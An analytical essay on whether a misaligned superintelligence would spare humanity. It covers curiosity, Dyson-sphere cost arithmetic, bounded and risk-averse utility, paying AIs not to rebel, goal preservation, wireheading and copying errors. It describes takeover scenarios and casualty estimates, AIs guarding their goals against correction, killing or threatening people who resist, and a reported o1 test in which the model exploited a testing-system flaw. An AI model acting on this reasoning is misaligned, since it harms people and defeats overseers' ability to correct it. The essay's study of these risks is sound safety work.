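The second row has a further problem. In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), Yudkowsky objected that, under Schmidhuber's theory, an agent rewarded for finding patterns could make its own supply of them. It could build a device that encrypted simple patterns and then revealed the keys one by one. Each key would make a mass of apparently random data suddenly easy to describe. The agent would get a steady stream of discoveries, probably many more than art, science or human company could provide.

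Musk's reply to Patel works best if the AI values variety, because the millionth copy of a robot adds very little and humans add something new. But as Patel pointed out, the AI could use Earth's resources to make a million different kinds of robot instead of copies. He said of humans that "we're not as interesting as the thing it could turn us into". Valuing variety protects people only if the AI values it enough to keep every kind of thing that already exists, and if living humans add something that a recording or a small sample wouldn't. An AI with these values is possible, though it might equally preserve harmful things such as smallpox. It might keep humans on Earth while it built stranger minds around other stars, as Patel also suggested.

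An AI's lasting interest in people wouldn't guarantee that they lived well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the outcome to be horrible if an AI regarded something like humans as the most fascinating thing possible. Wars and disasters fill more pages in history books than quiet decades do, and an AI that wanted to know how people behave under every kind of pressure would have to subject them to it. It might also change people to make them more interesting, or preserve them as historical relics. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an AI that valued its own history could keep human brains in something like amber, or store only a record of how their atoms were arranged.

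The comparison with chimpanzees supports this worry at least as much as it supports Musk. He told Patel that humans have chosen not to exterminate chimpanzees and have set up protected areas for them. But chimpanzees are endangered, and human interest in them hasn't always done them good. Scientists kept them in laboratories for decades because they resemble us, and the US National Institutes of Health decided to stop supporting biomedical research on them only in 2015. Many of the people who began protecting chimpanzees did so out of concern for the animals' welfare, not because they wanted more data.

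Asked about aliens in the December 2026 interview, Musk also suggested that people may be "simply too primitive" to interest more developed forms of life, according to Ведомости, in *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026). If this could explain why aliens haven't visited, an AI a million times more intelligent than humans might also find them uninteresting.

Accurate beliefs don't supply the missing concern either. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were very good at finding the truth about physics, and that this didn't make their governments safe to empower. Musk answered that scientists stuck in such a system needn't believe in it. This may be true of many of them, but it means their scientific ability is weak evidence of what they want.

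Musk doesn't seem to rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel that he would remind xAI's model, Grok, to expand human consciousness, and in a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, transcribed by Cockatoo, he said developers should make sure that AI "cares about humanity" and wants people to be happy. An AI with that goal would have a reason to protect people even after it had lost interest in them. Developers would still have to instil the goal reliably, but making an AI curious about humans in the right way would present the same difficulty.

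## Leaving humans alone because resources are plentiful

The last candidate strategy on Arbital's list is to let people keep the Earth. An AI with access to many stars might already have enough resources for everything else it wants, and so might do this. It would lose almost nothing by doing so, even though it would get nothing from humans in return.

### How little the Earth would cost

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. To keep life on Earth going, it would have to leave a gap for the sunlight that now falls on the planet. The Earth blocks a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is its radius. At the Earth's distance *R*, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*R*². The gap would therefore let through this fraction of the Sun's output:

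$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi R^2} = \left(\frac{r}{2R}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{6.37\times 10^{6}\ \text{m}}{2\times 1.496\times 10^{11}\ \text{m}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everybody alive, as Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). This is roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing food the usual way wastes most of the light. If the AI also had the rest of the Milky Way, which shines tens of billions of times as brightly as the Sun, the Earth's share would fall to around 10<sup>−20</sup>.

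An AI that planned to use billions of stars would still start with the Sun, and would probably use its energy to build and launch probes to the others. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) notes that the Sun is only 8 light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need more than 40 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the next-nearest star.

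### Why a small cost is not a reason to pay it

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in reply to people who want faster AI development and argue that superintelligences will spare the Earth because the solar system is so big. He compares the AI to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The Earth receives a fraction of the Sun's output equivalent to $77.18 of that fortune. Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but strangers can't count on getting it. He would pay "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky observes that the argument depends almost entirely on this condition and very little on the size of the fortune.

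The comparison would hold even if Arnault were generous. If he gave away all his money in random gifts of $77, he could make about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible uses for $77 than that. Any particular use would almost certainly go unfunded unless he had some reason to choose it.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) responds to the related suggestion that an AI would find more energy elsewhere. He argues that an AI indifferent to life can use both the Sun and the Earth's plants and animals, provided that harvesting the plants and animals yields more energy than it takes. He also mentions horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Horses still exist because some people like them, not because people became too rich to need the pasture.

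### Three utility functions

Whether plentiful resources make any difference depends on how the AI's utility grows as it gets more.

A paperclip maximizer's utility grows in proportion to its resources, so abundance does not make additional resources less valuable to it. The Earth's share of sunlight would produce the same number of extra paperclips whether the AI had one star or a billion, and each paperclip would be worth as much as the first.

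Suppose an AI wants exactly 1,000 boxes of paperclips and has made them. Further resources are worth nothing to it, so it has no reason to take the Earth, but it has no reason to protect the Earth either. If it could get rid of its waste heat in two ways, one of which would kill everybody, it would be indifferent between them. There is a formal theorem to this effect about agents that don't care what happens in some region of the universe. Such an AI may also be hard to satisfy completely, because it might have miscounted the boxes or somebody might steal one, and it could always use more energy to check and guard them.

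An AI with bounded utility may still use all the resources it can get if it can always raise its utility a little further. Arbital's example is an AI that wants a single button to stay pressed. Its utility is the probability that the button stays pressed, which can't exceed 1, but the AI might use up another star to raise that probability from 0.999 to 0.9999. According to Arbital, an agent will use every joule it can get if, for every plan, there is a slightly better one that uses one more joule.

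To see how much concern for humans would change the result, add a term for their survival:

$$\text{total utility} = V(\text{resources}) + w \times h$$

Here *V* is what the AI gets from its main goal, *h* is 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't, and *w* is the weight the AI gives to their survival. The AI spares them if *w* is larger than the loss in *V* from leaving the gap.

In the table, the Sun is the AI's only source of energy. The paperclip maximizer's scale runs from 0 for no energy to 1 for the Sun's whole output. The button's chance of failing is inversely proportional to the energy the AI uses, and is one in 10,000 if the AI uses the whole output.

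| What the AI wants | Loss from sparing the Earth | Weight at which it spares humans |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | Above 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| 1,000 boxes, already made and safe | 0 | Anything above 0 |
| The best chance of a pressed button | 4.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | Above 4.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |

Without the extra term, the first and third AIs take the Earth and the second might do anything. With it, a very slight concern for humans is enough to make all three leave the Earth alone. Abundance does make generosity easier for the third AI, because if it had ten stars like the Sun, giving up the same amount of sunlight would reduce its utility by only a hundredth as much. But *w* can also be negative, and a slight dislike of humans would be enough to make all three take the Earth.

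When resources are plentiful, even a tiny amount of concern for humans can be enough for an AI to leave them alone, but abundance doesn't create that concern. Whether an AI spares humans for this reason therefore depends on its goals, and much of the debate is about how common the necessary goals would be.

### Would a trained AI care slightly?

Soares's post was about an AI that is truly indifferent to humans. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, questioned whether real AIs would be indifferent. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its eventual resources. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference about people, for or against, would matter more to the AI than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year,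 and Christiano thought humanity would willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or even on treating fictional characters well.

He set out more of his reasoning in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He used "kindness" to mean caring, at least a little, about what weak existing creatures want for themselves, and estimated that humans would devote more than a millionth of their resources to it. Humans are our only example of highly intelligent minds, and they evolved this kindness without being designed for it, so he thought it odd to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind. AIs also learn by imitating humans, and developers expect them to behave considerately. If an AI's preferences are a jumble of many parts, there are many chances for one part to be kindness.

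In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky argues that human kindness is the product of many accidents. For example, people had to trade favours and weren't clever enough to keep explicit track of favours and kinship. An AI would have a different history. Christiano replied that a list of ten separate causes of kindness suggests there are many ways to acquire it. He found more compelling the objection that evolution stopped shaping human kindness before people were intelligent enough to reason their way around it, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. But he expected this continued training to remove kindness only if being kind was a disadvantage during it.

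Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but doubted that this would keep existing humans alive. The AI might replace them with a version it liked better. He compared this with people who preserve the natural world but, with enough power, might also redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. One participant in the *Cosmopolitan values* discussion loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without them. Christiano answered that people who tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated the help would normally try something else.

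*Being nicer than Clippy*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes niceness from wanting the universe to contain as much as possible of some valuable thing, such as pleasure. Human bodies are an inefficient way of producing pleasure, so an agent that wanted to maximize it would have a use for their atoms, just as a paperclip maximizer (the "Clippy" of the title) would. Niceness, as Carlsmith uses the word, means giving some weight to what others want because they want it. It includes respecting what belongs to them and helping them on their own terms when that takes few resources. An AI with a trace of niceness would have a reason to leave people alone, but one with a trace of interest in human-like happiness might not.

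Christiano's case seems strong against anyone who is nearly certain that AIs will be indifferent to humans, but it is weaker as a prediction that AIs' concern will be of the right kind. Another participant objected that an AI that picks up a trillionth of human kindness from its training might also pick up a trillionth of human cruelty, and Christiano agreed that an AI could well have preferences about people that conflict with what those people want. Humans are also a worrying precedent, since most people care a little about wild animals and humanity has still wiped out many species, often just by using the land they lived on.

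### When sparing humans is expensive

Giving up a billionth of the universe to spare humans is a small loss only for an AI that has already secured control and isn't in a hurry. Before it has control, sparing them could take a much larger share of what the AI expects to get.

Christiano thought pollution from very rapid industrial growth was a more plausible threat to people than a Dyson sphere. He guessed that keeping the planet habitable would slow that growth by something closer to a month than a year. For a patient AI planning to use resources for billions of years, a month is trivial. But an AI that valued everything 10% less for each year of delay would lose about 0.9% of the total value by waiting a month, which is nearly ten million times a billionth.

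Competition between AIs has a similar effect, and Christiano considered it the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. Suppose two equally matched AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect the atmosphere. It then has half as much industry as its rival, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. Soares disagreed about the danger because he expected one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, making any such contest short.

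Sparing people could also make a takeover more likely to fail. If it lowered the AI's chance of success from 99% to 98%, the expected loss would be 1% of everything the AI hoped to gain. An AI that cared about people just enough to give up a billionth of that total for them would not accept this loss. A weak AI might have no way to stop people resisting except by threatening or killing them. But it might also need human allies for a while, in which case killing fewer people would help it.

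Even after an AI took control, free humans might build a rival to it. Soares argued that killing them would be easier than watching them all. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could prevent humans from building a rival with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for each person would need little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. Their estimates seem right for an AI with factories throughout the solar system, but not for one that has just escaped from a data centre.

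An AI that cares slightly about humans might also look for a way to keep them alive that uses fewer resources than leaving them alone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, suggests that it could boil the oceans and keep everybody in a shelter, or scan people's brains and run them as software. Preserving the Earth would take the most resources of these options. Greenblatt estimates that it would use less than a billionth of the AI's resources, compared with perhaps a trillionth for running people as software.

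### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt has tried to estimate the combined effect of these considerations, though he describes his numbers as low-effort and very speculative. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all living people to die and puts the probability of human extinction at about 25%.

He thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He allows a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or were racing one another. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a roughly 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After adjusting for the possibility of stronger motives, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth would cause extinction. Most of the remaining risk of extinction comes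 from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want people dead.

The result depends heavily on the first of these numbers. One commenter on the post agreed with the structure of the argument but put the probability of any such motive at no more than 10% to 15%, and the probability that the AI cares about people for their own sake at only about 1%. Replacing 85% with 12% lowers the product from about 70% to about 10%.

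The same reader imagined an AI that cares slightly about people. It loses 1 unit of utility for every person it kills, gains 10 for each star humans can use as they like, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. This AI would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. But it would never give them a star of their own, because it gains more by using the star itself, so people would survive with just enough to live on.

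In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He later reduced this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%. These are subjective estimates, and both researchers regard a takeover as a disaster even if everyone survives it. The estimates show that researchers who take the danger seriously disagree widely about what an AI would do with people it no longer needed.

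### Building AIs that are easily satisfied

If goals that level off are safer, developers could try to create them on purpose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100. This is meant to let developers pay a misaligned AI not to rebel.

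Humans couldn't afford to pay an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that if such an AI had an even chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe, and it probably wouldn't believe the offer. According to Forethought, a sufficiently risk-averse AI might settle for something like 10 cents a day, which humans could afford and credibly promise.

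*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses agents of this kind as its target. Their utility from *x* dollars has the form

$$U(x) = 1 - e^{-0.01x}.$$

The $40 is worth 0.330 to such an agent and the gamble on $100 is worth 0.316, so it takes the $40. But it isn't timid about everything, and prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5. Since its utility can never exceed 1, even the whole universe is worth at most 1. If a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing, these are the guaranteed payments at which it would rather cooperate:

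| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $69 |
| 99% | $461 |
| 99.9999% | $1,382 |
| 100% | No amount is enough |

These sums look surprisingly small, but they assume the AI is certain of being paid. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that humans will break their promise, no payment can make the deal better than a rebellion that is 99% likely to succeed. Forethought accepts that the scheme won't work for AIs powerful enough to be almost sure of winning, and intends it for earlier systems. A reader worried that paying those systems would prevent a failed rebellion that could have served as a warning. The reply was that an AI that accepted payment to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning with less damage.

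Like the button-presser's utility function, the one above is bounded but can always be increased. A risk-averse AI with nobody left to stop it would therefore still gain slightly by taking the Earth. Risk aversion makes such an AI easier to bargain with while humans have some power over it, but doesn't make it leave them alone once they have none.

Researchers have only just begun to test whether training can produce this trait. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reports that a written description of the desired character, without labelled examples, made models about as risk-averse as other training methods did, or more so. This is encouraging, but choosing between gambles in a test is very different from turning down a real opportunity to seize power, which developers can't safely offer during training. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors was unsure whether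 the trait could be made reliable in a superintelligence, and argued only that the chances were good enough to justify trying.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers satisfy an AI's unintended desires when these are easy to satisfy. For example, an AI may come out of training with a desire for high reward. If developers satisfied that desire, the AI might concentrate on its work instead of looking for ways to cheat. The proposal is meant as a second line of defence, after trying to prevent unintended desires. It would do nothing about any other desires that were hard or impossible to satisfy.

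### Why easily satisfied AIs are not the default

The exception Arbital allows is an AI with both a bounded task and a penalty for side effects. Few possible goals have both features. Developers would have to build them in, which is some evidence that most AIs would lack them. If the attempt failed, the AI would default to seeking more resources.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about training. Limiting a goal in space, time and effort takes extra machinery, so if training left an AI with a hundred different wants, at least one would probably have no such limit, and one is enough to make the AI want more energy. An AI that was content with little also might not stay that way. It might build a successor that wasn't lazy, just as a lazy person with the power to create hard-working genies might find that the easiest thing to do.

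He also argues that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He thinks that training AIs on harder problems makes them more tenacious, and gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model in a 2024 security test. The program it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the secret text the model was looking for. This is good evidence that such training produces persistence. But the model had finished its task once it had the text, so the episode is weak evidence about whether it would have pursued anything more.

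Diminishing returns may be common, and the work on risk aversion does not show otherwise. Most people value their first $1,000 more than their hundredth, and an AI trained on human writing might acquire the same attitude without anyone intending it. It is rarer for additional resources to become worth nothing at all, and even an AI that reached that point would be indifferent to people unless it also cared about them.

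Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect trained AIs to have messy preferences. The more parts those preferences have, the more likely they are to include a slight concern for people, but also a desire that nothing can satisfy. An AI with both would spare the Earth only if it cared more about living people than about the sunlight that falls on Earth, and if it was still free to act on that concern after whatever it had done to gain control.

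## Abandoning its goal, or letting copies drift from it

An AI that doesn't care about people now might come to care about them later or produce other AIs that do. Two of the candidate convergent strategies Arbital rejects would allow this. In one, the AI realizes that other activities are more rewarding than paperclips. In the other, it copies itself carelessly, and random errors create AIs with different goals.

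### Judging a new goal by the present one

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that essentially any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so an AI could understand philosophy better than any human and still want only paperclips. Many people find this hard to believe. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that, if the thesis is right, a highly intelligent AI would not necessarily find paperclips or the decimals of pi pointless and turn to art or human happiness instead. David Hume argued in the 18th century that reason serves the passions and can never produce one by itself.

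The orthogonality thesis is only that such a mind is possible. We should expect it to keep its goal because it can judge a change only by its present goal. That is why Yudkowsky and Soares's titanium-cube AI declines to make itself capable of happiness. It can refuse even if it knows that it would be glad of the change, as some invented numbers show.

| What the AI does | Titanium cubes | Happiness |
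|---|---|---|
| Keeps its goal | 1,000 | 0 |
| Makes happiness its goal | 400 | 900 |

The AI now ranks these futures by the number of cubes, so it keeps its goal. If someone forced the change on it, it would rank the futures by happiness and refuse to change back.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reverse the example. An alien offers you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg not to be cured, because a cure would mean fewer cubes. Hardly anyone would see this as a reason to take the pill. In a similar example on Arbital, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows that more people would then be murdered.

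An agent will still change its goal if the change serves its current goal. Suppose developers could read an AI's goals and were about to delete any AI that wanted paperclips. A paperclip maximizer might do best to adopt a goal the developers approved of, if the new goal would also lead it to make some paperclips. Goal preservation is therefore a tendency with exceptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow still finds a bias towards it.

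### Could reasoning show that a goal is pointless?

People sometimes reason their way out of wanting something. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt just as much and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar, so he hasn't made a factual mistake, but his preference still seems irrational. If better reasoning could show him this, perhaps it could also show an AI that there is no point in filling the universe with paperclips.

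Supporters of this argument add that a superintelligence would have to discover many truths that nobody can observe, such as mathematical ones, and might discover moral truths in the same way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that a paperclip maximizer able to deceive everyone would need to know more about moral philosophy than any human. He accepts that it might never use this knowledge to question its goal, but he doesn't think anyone should assume that.

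The argument assumes that some moral truths hold regardless of what anyone wants, which many philosophers accept and many deny. Even if such truths exist, an AI might not find them. The man who ignores future Tuesdays doesn't contradict himself, and neither does a paperclip maximizer, so if reasoning works mainly by removing contradictions, it could leave the AI with a consistent outlook in which paperclips come first. The AI might also learn that suffering is bad without this affecting its choices, just as a person can learn that a food is unhealthy and keep eating it.

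Defenders of the argument reply that people act this way because they are weak-willed, and that a fully rational AI would do whatever it had most reason to do. This may be true if "rational" includes caring about the right things. But developers can make a system better at predicting and planning without making it rational in that sense, and those abilities are enough to make a misaligned AI dangerous.

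The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that a general AI might change its final goal as its understanding of the world developed. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to him, sets out the reasoning behind the opposite view. A system that is purely fixated on maximising its utility function, and intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function, will never choose that action.

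Real systems may not meet either condition. An AI that comes out of training with conflicting aims might drop one because it interferes with several others. An AI's goal might also rest on a mistaken picture of the world. Suppose developers trained an AI to protect people's souls, and it concluded that nobody has one. It would have to decide what to protect instead, and its original goal might not determine the answer. Peter de Blanc discussed this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

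These are good reasons to doubt that a trained AI would keep exactly the goals it started with. But in each case, the AI revises its goals by drawing on other things it already cares about. An AI that wanted people's approval, among other things, might on reflection come to care about them more deeply. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants 200 different things, including an inhuman kind of symmetry and computer code that uses memory elegantly. If none of the 200 had anything to do with people, the AI would probably reflect and end up with a tidier version of the same list. Whether an AI comes to value something better therefore depends on the goals it starts with, unless there are moral truths that would motivate any intelligent mind.

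### The timing problem

The standard reply also assumes that an agent would be making a mistake if it gave up its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish instrumental rationality, which people show insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Instrumental Rationality*, 2013), from choosing ends for good reasons. The case for instrumental convergence relies only on instrumental rationality, and they argue that an agent can give up its goal without ever violating it.

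In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever somebody presents her with it. On Monday night, she decides to abandon this goal. On Tuesday, a friend offers her cake and she declines. She turned down cake only after abandoning the goal, so they argue that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time.

The obvious objection is that she went wrong on Monday night. A critic makes this point in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, using another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it. The critic argues that she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

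Southan and colleagues anticipated the objection. They answer that abandoning her goal can't make Marian fail at it while she still has it, because the failure comes later, when the goal is no longer hers. The critic replies that irrationality consists in not taking a necessary means, whether or not failure follows, and that keeping the goal is one such means.

The critic seems to be right about anyone who wants a result in the world. On the first day, Marian wants a blue wall, not merely to act in line with whatever she wants at the time. But the disagreement matters less for predicting AI than it may appear to, because Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claims only that AIs wouldn't be instrumentally irrational if they abandoned their goals, not that they will abandon them. Under Arbital's definition, a strategy is convergent if the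 best policy for most goals includes it, whether or not it would be irrational to do otherwise. Keeping the goal meets that definition.

Another participant in the discussion expressed the remaining difference in symbols. Let *V*<sub>t</sub> be the way the agent ranks outcomes at time *t*, and let *s*<sub>t</sub> be the state of the world at that time. An agent could then maximise either of these totals:

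$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

An agent that maximises the total on the left judges the whole future by its current goal, so it wants to keep that goal. An agent that maximises the total on the right judges each moment by the goal it will have then, so it would like to acquire goals that are easy to satisfy.

The participant thought developers were likely to build AIs that judge the future by their present goals, because humans are roughly like this, current AIs seem to be a bit like this, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that aren't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it relies on assumptions about what AIs will be like, whereas the convergence thesis was supposed to cover minds unlike any we know.

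### Three ways to value the future

The agent that prefers easy goals had already appeared in formal work. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite themselves. In one of their models, each time the agent acts in the world, it also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any utility function at any time, which exaggerates what a real system could do. But if an agent with this much freedom leaves its goal alone, an agent with less freedom should too.

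They describe a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves and tries to maximise a reward for winning. The designers expect it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always gives the top score. It then only has to make sure nobody restores the old one.

Whether an agent would use such a bug depends on how it values its future. Everitt and colleagues consider three possibilities:

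- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future behaviour as if it would always go on acting on that function.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how it would behave after a change.

An invented example shows what each of them would do. A factory AI scores each day from 0 to 1 by how many paperclips it makes, and it expects to score 0.6 tomorrow. It could replace its utility function with one that always awards 1. Suppose it would then stop running the factory, so the old function would give tomorrow a score of 0.

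| Type of agent | Expected score if it keeps its goal | Expected score if it changes its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0 | Protects its goal |

The ignorant agent expects to score 0.6 after the change because it thinks it would keep making paperclips. Its indifference isn't safe, since any slight advantage could lead it to switch. For example, it would adopt the new function if that function took less electricity to compute. It would also have no reason to guard against accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues say that a Mars rover modifies itself if it drives into a rock and damages its computer, because its later behaviour will be different.

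They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent could still make changes that don't affect what it does, such as speeding up its code. Its designers wouldn't need to add a penalty for self-modification, and such a penalty could also discourage these useful changes.

Bill Hibbard published an earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He shows that an agent will never change its utility function if it modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases the value it expects. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard established only that one of the best policies leaves the agent unmodified, while others might not. They show that all the best policies of a realistic agent are essentially non-modifying.

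These theorems apply to agents that plan perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak found that the guarantee fails for agents with limited rationality. Such an agent can make a series of changes to itself that each look harmless and gradually end up with different goals. Early AIs may therefore be more likely to lose their goals by mistake than later ones are to give them up on purpose.

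In these models, a realistic agent protects its goal whether it wants paperclips, diamonds or human happiness, so goal preservation counts as convergent among agents that plan this way. An AI may not plan this way, however, and Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build one of the other two types.

Of the three, the hedonistic agent is most like Arbital's AI that finds other activities more rewarding than paperclips. But it would be unlikely to choose art or friendship, since either can go badly and it could choose a goal that can't fail. People would remain a threat to it as long as they could change its goal back.

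### The delusion box

An AI could also make itself look successful by falsifying what it observes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a box between the world and an agent's sensors. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything, and how it uses the box depends on its goal.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
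|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Shows itself the highest possible reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as success | Shows itself those observations, if this is quicker than earning them |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation | Shows itself something dull and predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out false theories of the world | Avoids relying on it, because invented observations rule out nothing |

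The reward-seeker doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent gives the box a probability *P*, and it expects an average reward of *r* in a world where the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P*, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if everything goes perfectly in the worlds without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

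$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

If *r* is 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If *r* is 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a drug user, except that it can still reason and receive information about the world. It falsifies only its reward, while the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations entirely and so stop receiving information about the world.

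The second half of the paper suggests that a self-deceiving agent could endanger others. Ring and Orseau now also let the environment alter the agent's program, so that the agent can in effect die. The reward-seeker can have the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact, so under reasonable circumstances it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal-seeker may look for a safe place before it starts deceiving itself, which it might reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. An AI that wanted only to enjoy its false observations could regard anyone able to unplug it as a threat. Ring and Orseau present most of these claims as informal arguments rather than proofs.

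All three agents that misuse the box have goals about their own inputs. Hibbard proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead. A paperclip maximizer built this way would predict that the box could show it more paperclips without creating any, so it would have no reason to use the box. In AI research, "wireheading" means getting reward by tampering with the reward signal, and *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* presents Hibbard's approach as the natural way to avoid it.

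The approach works only if the agent's model is accurate, but a bad model causes simpler disasters too. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. Self-deception of this kind is therefore goal-dependent, because it is useful to agents that want certain inputs but not to agents that want certain things to be true.

### Copying errors

An AI that never wanted to change its goal might still produce AIs with other goals by accident. If it spread through space by building machines that copied themselves, each generation might introduce errors and pass them on to the next. Life on Earth diversified in a similar way. A human child typically has several dozen mutations that neither parent had. After enough generations, some of the AI's descendants might want something quite different from paperclips, and a few might care about people.

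Digital copying is different because the AI can make errors as rare as it likes. Suppose a copying process gets one bit in a million wrong, and the AI's program is 10<sup>10</sup> bits long, or a little over a gigabyte. A single copy will contain about 10,000 errors. But the AI can make three copies and set each bit to the value that at least two of them agree on. The result is then wrong only where two or more copies have the same bit wrong. With *p* for the error rate, the chance of this is

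$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-12}.$$

With five copies, at least three have to be wrong about the same bit. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance is about 10*p*<sup>3</sup>, or 10<sup>−17</sup>.

| Copies compared | Errors per bit | Expected errors in the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10,000 |
| 3 | 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.03 |
| 5 | 10<sup>−17</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> |
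| 7 | 3.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |

With three copies, about 3% of programs would contain an error, and with five, about one in ten million would. If the AI sent one program to each of 100 billion stars, five copies would still leave about 10,000 faulty programs. With seven copies, there would be about a 3.5% chance of even one faulty program.

Majority voting works only if the errors are independent. If a faulty machine makes the same mistake in every copy, voting won't correct it. The AI could guard against this by computing a short fingerprint of the original program and having each new machine start only if its own program's fingerprint matches. A random error would have roughly a one in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of leaving a 256-bit fingerprint unchanged.

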